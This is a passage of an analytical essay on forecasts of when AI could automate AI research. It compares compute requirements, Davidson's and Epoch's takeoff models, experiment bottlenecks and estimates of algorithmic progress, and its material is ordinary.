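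Still, the count can be converted into a figure to compare with the older estimates. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP to train, so 5 more OOMs gives 2e30 in 2023 FLOP. Aschenbrenner put algorithmic progress at about half an OOM a year. Converting to 2020 FLOP at that rate gives about 6e31. The full range of 3 to 6 OOMs gives 6e29 to 6e32.

### The milestones of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the target narrowed from research to coding. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicted when the leading AI company would have a Superhuman Coder (SC), which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast. With 5 percent of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the SC as it has human research engineers. The tasks include setting up experiments but not deciding which ones to run, so an SC needs no research taste.

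The same group changed its main coding milestone in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace a company's entire coding staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a more exact test: whether the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could pass this test while people were still better at some coding tasks, as long as the company would lose more by giving up the AI than by firing the engineers. The definition also sets no speed or price requirement. An AC is therefore somewhat easier to build than an SC.

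The group's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), again includes research taste. This AI matches the taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI R&D, which makes human researchers obsolete. In the group's model, automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one.

In February 2026 METR published a forecast by Thomas Kwa that 99 percent of AI R&D would be automated in about 2032. This milestone covers research as well as coding, so it should be harder to reach than AC. It should be easier than SAR, because people still do the last 1 percent, which could include the hardest decisions.

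The table lists the milestones from easiest to hardest, as far as their definitions allow.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (2025) | Contribute more to the leading AI company's coding than all its human software engineers |
| Superhuman Coder (2025) | Do any coding task of the company's best engineer, 30 times as fast and in many copies |
| Cotra's revised target (2022) | Do most tasks in machine learning research and engineering, making progress many times faster |
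| Aschenbrenner's automated researcher (2024) | Do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer |
| 99 percent automation (2026) | Do 99 percent of AI R&D |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (2025) | Do all AI R&D, with the research taste of the best human |
| Davidson's AGI (2023) | Do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (2025) | Surpass the company's best researcher by twice that person's lead over its median researcher |
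| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (2025) | At least match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence (2025) | Surpass the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The order of the middle targets is the least certain. Cotra's revised target depends on how much faster progress becomes, so it could come before SC if experiments need little compute, or well after it otherwise. SAR and Davidson's AGI could also arrive in either order, because SAR must equal the best person in one field while AGI must equal ordinary professionals in all fields. Cotra's original target, set in 2020, belongs near Davidson's AGI.

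The dates for these milestones also refer to different events. Cotra's 2020 model gives the year when someone could afford the training run, while AI 2027 gives the year when a company has the finished system, which would normally be later.

### Comparing figures for different milestones

Showing that a milestone needs less compute than before takes two estimates for that same milestone. A forecaster who publishes one figure for all remote work and later a smaller one for AI research has not shown this, because the two figures are for different milestones.

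Cotra wrote in her update that she had seen few signs in those two years that training a model to learn difficult new skills would take less compute than she had thought. She had instead concluded that the first transformative models probably would not need that ability.

Her argument can still justify an earlier date for the old milestone. Suppose that automating AI research takes 1e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and automating all remote work takes 1e35. If effective compute grows 3.6x a year from GPT-3's level, it reaches these thresholds in 2035 and about 2041. But if AI researchers appear in 2035 and make effective compute grow ten times as fast, in OOMs per year, the remaining three OOMs take about half a year instead of more than five. AI able to do all remote work then arrives in about 2036 because of the faster growth, though it still requires 1e35 FLOP. The example exaggerates the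 effect, since AI researchers could not speed up the building of chip factories as much as software progress.

Aschenbrenner's implied 6e31 FLOP is for automating AI research, while Davidson's 1e36, about 16,000 times higher, is for AGI. On Davidson's figures, fully automating AI research would take between 1e32 and 1e36 FLOP, since 1e32 would be enough to automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks but only part of AI R&D. Aschenbrenner is still more optimistic than Davidson about AI research, but their estimates for it could differ by much less than a factor of 16,000.

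## Growth models in which AI speeds up its own development

In 2023, Davidson published the model that Cotra had called for in her 2022 update. In this model, AI that can do some of a researcher's work speeds up research. Faster research raises effective compute, which lets developers train AI that can do more of the work.

Forecasters call this process takeoff. Davidson measures it from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand the tasks to AI within a year if they made it a priority. This measure tracks what AI could do, and actual use may lag behind.

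The feedback loop makes effective compute grow faster but does not change how much is required. Davidson took the requirement from Cotra and made two adjustments. He added one order of magnitude, because AI that can do all cognitive tasks (AGI) is harder to build than transformative AI. He also lowered the probability of needing more compute than evolution used, from 10 percent to 4 percent.

### The gap between partial and full automation

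Davidson's median estimate is that AGI requires 1e36 FLOP. His best guess for AI that can do 20 percent of tasks is 1e32 FLOP, which is 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) less. The evidence for that gap is weak, and Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude possible.

Davidson guesses that two more improvements the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would cover the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, so the gap would be about five orders of magnitude. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap, of about two orders of magnitude. People with 10 percent larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average. A very speculative extrapolation from this is that a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute.

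The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale. But AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so it might automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive work long before it can do the rest. Davidson makes this point himself, and it is a good reason to prefer the larger figure. However, companies find it hard to hand over a fifth of a job when its tasks depend on one another, so AI that can take over part of a job with little reorganisation may be nearly good enough to do all of it.

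The model interpolates between the two requirements and extends the curve below 20 percent. With Davidson's best guesses, its code gives these values:

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Training compute, 2020 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4e30 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 |
| 20% | 1e32 |
| 50% | 5e33 |
| 100% | 1e36 |

### The growth equations

The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

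effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of algorithms. Because the quantities multiply, their growth rates add up. Software and hardware improve through research, and the relationship Davidson fitted to past data amounts to:

software = a × (all software research so far)^1.25

FLOP per dollar = b × (all hardware research so far)^5

The constants a and b only set the scale. Each doubling of the research total brings 1.25 doublings of software efficiency or five doublings of the computation a dollar buys. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because progress comes from research but continues at the same rate only if research keeps growing. A field that does the same amount of research every year takes longer each time to double its total.

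Investment rises slowly until AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, when the world "wakes up" to AI's potential. The software research total then grows by 25 percent a year, so software improves by 1.25 × 25, or 31 percent, a year and doubles every 2.2 years. Spending on hardware research grows by 17 percent a year, world spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and developers devote a rising share of those chips to the largest training run.

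Automation then multiplies the research that people do. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks and people move to the others. If AI merely keeps up with people on each task, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI workers are far more numerous than people, output rises further, up to a ceiling:

maximum gain = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how much the tasks still done by humans limit total output. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. With that value, automating half of the tasks raises output between 2x and 8x, and automating three quarters raises it between 4x and 64x.

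Davidson applies this method separately to the wider economy, hardware research and software research. Growth in the wider economy matters because a richer world spends more on chips. AI research has somewhat lower training requirements than the wider economy, so AI automates it sooner. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that automating 40 percent of research tasks would speed up AI research about 1.8 times, compared with 1.3 times for 20 percent.

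The sectors also have different physical limits. Some tasks need machines that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that with unlimited AGI but no extra machines, the world economy would grow sixfold and hardware research would go 100 times as fast. In software research, the equivalent limit is the computers that run experiments.

### Dates and sensitivity

With Davidson's best guesses, crossing the four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years through human investment alone, but about five with AI's help. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, redrawing any that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. He then repeated the simulations with a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP.

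| Result | Median requirement 1e36 | Median requirement 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of full automation by | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance by | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% chance by | 2070 | 2044 |
| Median takeoff, whole economy | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Median takeoff, AI research only | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |

Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by about ten years. It also shortens takeoff, because the gap between partial and full automation cannot be larger than the distance to AGI, and developers can cross a small gap quickly just by putting more of the world's chips into one training run. Davidson personally puts the chance that takeoff lasts under a year at 25 percent, after allowing for delays and sudden jumps that the model leaves out. He would raise this to 40 percent with a median requirement of 1e31.

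The compute requirement affects the length of takeoff more than any other input. The next most important inputs are, in order, the size of the gap, how much progress suffers when more researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research.

The feedback loop makes the date less sensitive to the requirement, because weaker AI has more time to help when AGI is very hard to build. Davidson compares three cases in which the gap widens with the requirement. Cotra's model gives 2043 for 1e33 FLOP, 2050 for 1e36 and 2062 for 1e39, a spread of 19 years. Davidson's gives 2038, 2044 and 2050 for the same requirements, a spread of 12.

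These dates don't account for the fact that a model that runs for longer on a problem can often match one with a larger training run. Davidson estimates that this could lower the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude and bring his best-guess date forward by about five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's model originally gave a date of 2040 with his settings, and that it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data on compute and algorithms.

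### Kokotajlo's 3e29

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote part of Davidson's summary post and later co-wrote AI 2027, praised the model in a comment and urged readers to enter their own values. He suggested rerunning it with 3e29 FLOP, the median requirement he had used with Cotra's framework almost two years earlier to write a story about the next five years of AI.

He also recommended two optional changes. One was to reduce the gap to 100x. With a gap of 10,000x and a requirement of 3e29 FLOP, AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work with a training run of 3e25 FLOP, only ten times the largest run Davidson cited. The other was to double the returns to software research, which Davidson had halved out of caution, to 2.5. In the model with all three changes, AI automates 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028.

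*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. That is close to 32 percent, but the comparison is rough because the share had been 1 percent in March and covers one company's work rather than all research tasks.

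Kokotajlo's figure of 3e29 is 6.5 orders of magnitude below Davidson's 1e36. Both men accepted the equations, but these take the compute requirement as an input, and in Cotra's framework that requirement depends on how much one trusts each anchor. On a logarithmic scale, 3e29 is halfway between the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, while 1e36 is between the medians of the medium- and long-horizon anchors. A forecaster who expects training on short tasks to be enough will end up near Kokotajlo's figure, and one who doubts it will end up near Davidson's.

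The evidence available in 2023 could not settle this, because the largest run Davidson cited, 3e24 FLOP, was five orders of magnitude below even Kokotajlo's figure. By 2026 the evidence had begun to help. If algorithms improved 10x a year, a 2026 run of 1e26 FLOP is well past Kokotajlo's figure, yet AI still cannot do all cognitive work. If they improved 3x a year, the same run is only about a quarter of that figure.

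### Odd results from the model

A critic who examined the model's code found that some inputs have strange effects. Raising Davidson's compute estimate for the hardest tasks from 1e36 to 1e39, while leaving the estimate for the easiest 20 percent unchanged, widens the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven. The model's wake-up then comes about two and a half years sooner, although one would expect early automation to arrive on the same date as before.

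This happens because the code extends the curve below 20 percent by spacing points in proportion to the gap above 20 percent, so a wider gap lowers those points. In this example, the compute needed to automate 5 percent of tasks falls from about 4e30 to 3e29 FLOP, even though there is no new evidence about those tasks. When the critic rewrote the code to remove this dependence, the wake-up date did not change and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

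Davidson argues that if tasks are bunched together above 20 percent, they are probably bunched together below it too. This is a reasonable default, but it means that users can't change their assumptions about hard tasks without also changing those about easier ones.

The critic also disputed Davidson's conclusion from the model that, for a given requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years, since useful AI then arrives later and has less time to help. This holds when only the gap changes, but whatever makes takeoff slow may also make automation less useful. When the critic widened the gap, strengthened the bottleneck from human tasks and removed the option of giving AI more time to think, takeoff became slower and AGI came later.

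I find the second objection more serious than the first, since rewriting a curve is easy and nobody knows how the inputs vary together.

 What Davidson presents as a rule about takeoff and dates is safer to read as a property of the model.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, keeps the feedback loop but replaces the investment growth that Davidson set by hand with the choices of an imaginary planner. The planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

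Software research follows an equation of the same family as Davidson's:

growth rate of software = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is the current efficiency of software, I is spending on research, and θ sets the scale. A positive φ means progress gets harder as software improves, and a λ below 1 means doubling spending less than doubles the pace of progress.

The accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), sets the default requirement for automating all tasks at about 3e36 FLOP, within a range from 1e33 to 1e41, figures it takes from Cotra. In the model, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start. That share begins to rise at about 4e30 FLOP and grows by the same amount with each order of magnitude until it reaches 100 percent. Extra compute at inference can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, so a training run of 1e34 FLOP is enough for full automation, though running the AI then takes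 a lot of compute.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE, with its median settings, predicts AGI in 2034, six years earlier than Davidson's model does with its original settings. The earlier date is not evidence that AGI needs less compute, since both models take their compute requirement from Cotra.

The date also depends on behaviour that nobody has observed. At the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on AI. Actual investment in compute in 2024 was about $200 billion, by the paper's estimate. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic and advises against reading the model's outputs as precise predictions. It also says in its guide to the model that the outputs are not its own forecasts.

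Another problem, which makes the date too late, is that GATE measures effective compute in 2025 FLOP but uses Cotra's figures, which are in 2020 FLOP, without converting them. If algorithms improved 3x a year, the conversion would lower the requirement by a factor of 243, to about 1e34 FLOP.

### Would a shortage of experiments hold AI researchers back?

Forecasters disagree about how far automated researchers could make up for scarce experiments by choosing better ones.

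Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves each year by:

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is research compute, L is research labour, and F combines them into research effort. φ has the opposite sign from GATE's, and ideas get harder to find if φ is below 1. The most important parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. With compute fixed, unlimited labour produces unlimited research effort if σ is above 1, but effort has an upper limit if σ is below 1.

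That ceiling depends heavily on σ. If labour and compute start out equal and have equal weight in F, unlimited labour raises research effort at most fourfold when σ is two thirds, and by at most 19 percent when σ is 0.2. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration from labour alone but still allows a useful speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in A with compute held fixed. With σ above 1, this happens if φ + λ is above 1, which they consider possible. With σ below 1, it happens only if φ is above 1, which they find implausible because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

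They estimated σ from what companies buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by using far more compute per researcher. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

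They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

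The data are not enough to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it dropped to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently.

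Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence mixed. They accept that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they argue that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and may learn to do it better. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI would escape the bottleneck only if it kept getting better at extrapolating. If a company can learn from experiments a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand times as many, but that gain happens only once.

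*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* offers another way around a shortage of experiments, because better research taste still helps after the shortage has made faster coding less useful. One of its forecasters adds that companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs less compute. Neither idea is supported by a measurement comparable to Whitfill and Wu's, which is itself weak.

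Some later work leaves the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute among several possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour, data and the compute for training and running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) excludes experiment compute and models only how AI labour replaces human labour.

The potential effects are largest once AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that each doubling of research effort would then yield between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of progress. If that held and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A severe shortage of experiments would prevent this.

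The date of full automation depends less on whether experiment compute limits software research than on how much compute automation requires. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference between his dates and Cotra's to help from earlier AI, and part of that help goes to hardware research and the wider economy. Even if a shortage of experiment compute blocked every gain in software research, full automation would therefore be delayed by less than six years. The gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude between Davidson's and Kokotajlo's compute estimates would equal about 12 years of growth at 3.6x a year.

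## Measurements of algorithmic progress and compute growth

Researchers could use existing models to estimate how fast effective compute was growing, though they could not measure how much compute full automation would take. They found that effective compute was growing several times faster than Cotra had assumed. At constant growth, this correction alone means that a requirement of 1e36 FLOP would be met ten years earlier. The same research also raised doubts about whether effective compute is a single quantity.

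### The image classifiers behind the 2020 forecast

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet (2012), and counted the FLOP this took. EfficientNet-B0 (2019) needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, so algorithmic efficiency grew about 1.7x per year.

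Other evidence pointed to similar rates. The time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over two decades, and an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with the compute required for a given task halving every two to three years, or efficiency improving about 1.3x to 1.4x a year. In a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, she explains that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, which many researchers could work on directly. They couldn't do the same for transformative AI because it didn't exist yet. Progress would have to come as a by-product of work on other tasks, and might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

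The adjustment accounts for only a third of the error. Algorithms for language models later appeared to improve by about 3x a year, and on a logarithmic scale, 1.7x is a third of the way from 1.3x to 3x. The other two thirds come from the difference between image classifiers and language models.

### Estimates for language models

Hernandez and Brown could retrain every model themselves. Retraining large language models is too expensive, so researchers infer algorithmic progress from published results. They need each model's training compute, its release date and some measure of its capability. Developers often keep training compute secret, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to full marks.

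One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. This can be very inaccurate when there are few models to compare. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly improvement over a year gives 5^12, or about 240 million times.

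The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did this with about 230 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by about 3x a year. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 64x. The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

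Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled the problem of short-lived benchmarks by combining 38 of them into one scale. Their model predicts each score as follows:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place an early model and a recent one on the same scale even if those two share no benchmarks. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

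The next step separates compute from everything else:

C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a generation share a training method but differ in size, so compute should explain most of the difference between them. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

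This rate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The second LLaMA generation alone gives 4x a year, and the third alone gives 20x. The uncertainty range across all three generations is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues suspect that something is wrong with the 20x figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 was higher, at 10x a year, partly because Epoch tries to include improvements made after the initial training, such as reinforcement learning. Very little public data exists on how much compute those improvements take. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates to get 2.5x a year, but its main estimate is for the compute needed to run a model. That affects how many AI researchers a company could run, not how much compute it takes to train them.

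| Source | What became cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Training an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7x | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training of language models | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given level on the combined benchmark scale | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, including later stages | 10x | 2x to 50x |
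| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly running a model | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

The central estimates for training rise over time, but this does not show that progress sped up, because the later figures cover more stages of training and use different measures of capability.

Growth in physical compute is easier to track than algorithmic progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about 5x a year for the models that use the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1x for a broader set of notable models, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses 3.6x. Over ten years, the difference between 3.6x and 5x a year compounds to 1.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 14 for Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, 2x to 50x a year.

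Those 14 orders of magnitude have a large effect on the projected date. If the requirement is 1e36 FLOP and physical compute grows 3.6x a year from GPT-3's level, algorithmic progress of 2x a year meets the requirement in about 2035. Progress of 3x a year moves the date to 2032, 10x to 2028, and 50x to before the end of 2026.

### Which inputs were wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch AI's later data. It splits effective compute into four factors: spending on chips, the computation a dollar buys, the length of training runs, and algorithms.

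Cotra and Davidson were close on the first two. Both expected spending to grow enormously, and it did. They left out the third, although companies were training each model for longer, which raises training compute even without more chips. Their forecasts of algorithmic progress were far too low, at about 1.3x a year compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 3.0x.

Multiplying the factors gives expected total growth of 3.6x a year and observed total growth of 10.7x. The expected total includes 1.3x from algorithms, so it implies that physical compute would grow about 2.8x a year, compared with 3.6x in the data. Algorithms therefore account for about three quarters of the gap in total growth on a logarithmic scale. Correcting only the algorithmic estimate would have raised the forecast to 8.3x a year, and growth at that rate reaches 1e36 FLOP only a year and a half later than growth at 10.7x.

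The essay suggests that algorithmic progress looked slow because matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, with most of the simple improvements already made. Frontier language models had more room to improve. This fits the evidence that gains are larger for harder targets. It also means that the 3.0x estimate, like the 1.7x estimate, applies to a particular kind of model at a particular scale.

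### The rerun of Davidson's model

The essay's data come from John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025. The essay reports that with Epoch AI's numbers the model predicts AGI in 2030, instead of around 2040. Crox updated the growth measurements but also lowered the compute requirement, so the ten-year shift can't be attributed to the new measurements alone.

The first change raised the growth of effective compute to about 12x a year by combining physical compute growth of 4x to 5x with algorithmic progress of 3x. In Davidson's equations, software improves only as fast as research effort allows, so Crox had to assume that research effort grows by 2.4x a year, where Davidson had assumed 18 percent plus population growth. The higher rate is plausible for recent years, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites staff growth of about 2.3x a year at OpenAI, but companies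 may not be able to sustain it.

The second change based the estimate on what AI could already do. Crox judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate between 1 and 10 percent of the tasks in AI research and development, with a central guess of 2.5 percent. Training those models had taken about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, measured in 2022 FLOP. Davidson's best guess is that going from 1 percent automation to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so going from 2.5 percent takes slightly less. Full automation would then need about 2e32 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than Davidson's figure of 1e36.

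| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The headline date of 2030 is the average over several scenarios, some of which have growth slowing down as training runs become too expensive.

Faster growth alone moved the date by five or six years, and lowering the requirement alone moved it by about eight. The effect of growth is smaller than in the simple division because Davidson's original model already included AI speeding up its own development, so growth accelerated in the 2030s even when it started slowly.

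The second change also rests on weaker evidence. Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to ground in data. Using 1 percent instead raises the requirement to about 1e33, and using 10 percent lowers it to roughly 3e31. The gap of six orders of magnitude matters more, and it is still Davidson's guess. But anchoring the requirement to existing AI improves on anchoring it only to the brain, because forecasters can check the result as models improve.

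Crox's central scenario roughly fits the evidence so far. It had AI able to do at least 20 percent of AI research and development tasks by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's figure for August was 26 percent. The aggressive scenario, which had full automation by the end of 2026, was wrong.

Crox describes the error in growth as 2.5x a year against 12x, while the essay gives 3.6x against 10.7x. Both higher figures use 3x for algorithms and differ only in physical compute. The lower figures differ because Davidson's model has no single growth rate. Crox combined several of the model's settings, in which the world economy grows by 3 percent a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19 percent, and the share of those chips used for training by about 55 percent, while software improves by about 25 percent. With slow gains in computation per dollar, the total is about 2.5x. In Davidson's own summary,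 growth from human investment starts at about 5x a year and later slows to 2.5x, so the essay's 3.6x falls within that range.

The choice of growth rate affects how large the mistake looks. At a constant 2.5x a year, getting from GPT-3's training compute to 1e36 FLOP takes 31 years, about nine years longer than at 3.6x.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these calculations multiply physical compute by a factor for algorithmic progress. This is only correct if a better method saves the same fraction of compute in every training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it does by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, such as better optimisers and better ways of encoding word order.

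Together, the innovations tested in the experiments reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM. Multiplying their separate effects gives a factor of 21.7, so the gains overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations outside the experiments still gives a factor of less than 100 at small scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found a gain of about 22,000 times over roughly a decade.

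Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that most of the gain appears only in large training runs. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM and the benefit of the Chinchilla rule both grow with compute. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360x. The switch to the Transformer contributed 352x and the Chinchilla rule 3.7x, which together make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

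In the earlier study, the Transformer accounted for only about a fifth of all progress, based on a gain of 7x. Gundlach and colleagues quote a gain of 60x from the same study, which would raise the share to two fifths. If the newer result is right, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of discoveries came from applying two old ones at larger and larger scales.

The same models can seem to improve quickly or not at all, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63 percent a year. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of the same size, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

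*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows the problem with a deliberately extreme formula. The usual assumption is that capability C equals A × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. Suppose instead that:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. As long as algorithmic quality (A) exceeds compute (T), capability (C) equals T², so a hundredfold increase in compute raises capability ten thousandfold. A researcher who assumes C = A × T will wrongly attribute a factor of 100 to better algorithms. If compute stays fixed, even a huge improvement in algorithms does not raise capability.

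Real algorithms are unlikely to behave so starkly, and the evidence that they depend on scale is incomplete. The largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters. Epoch AI also points out that AI improved considerably in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of methods.

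### Better algorithms or better data?

Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that better training data account for most of the measured gains.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study by Patel and Han, tested this for pretraining, the initial stage of training. They combined training methods and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 1e19 FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

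Multiplying these numbers also does not give the combined gain. Their product is 44, but changing both together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, which is true of benchmark scores, where the effects roughly add up, but not of savings in compute, the quantity that forecasters need.

Their result may not hold for the largest models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering helps them more. Many changes in method were also meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and small experiments cannot measure that benefit. But their study and the one by Gundlach and colleagues both found much slower progress at small scale than is usually estimated for frontier models.

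The source of the gains matters because gains from better data can run out. Most of the data sets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same scrape of the internet, and better selection can only help so much. Developers also train models on the output of other models, which can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capability of the larger BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT learned from. A company building the most capable model yet has no better model to learn from.

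Better data may also help with some tasks and not others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models also described newer ones well, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising. Some of the stability could come from benchmarks where scores were already near the maximum, but the result makes it hard to believe that algorithmic progress happens at the same rate for every skill.

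Cotra worried in 2020 that progress on narrow benchmarks would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Her estimate was much too low, but the worry was reasonable and applies equally to automating AI research. A method that cuts the compute needed to reach a given score in mathematics by a factor of ten does not necessarily do the same for training a model to do research well.

### What this means for requirements in effective compute

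The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, acknowledged in 2026 that effective compute has no meaning without a measure of capability, since someone has to decide when two models are equally good. The group also wrote that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seemed increasingly doubtful. It now displays its forecasts in ECI points by default. But it still assumes that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of points, so the new scale has most of the same difficulties as the old one.

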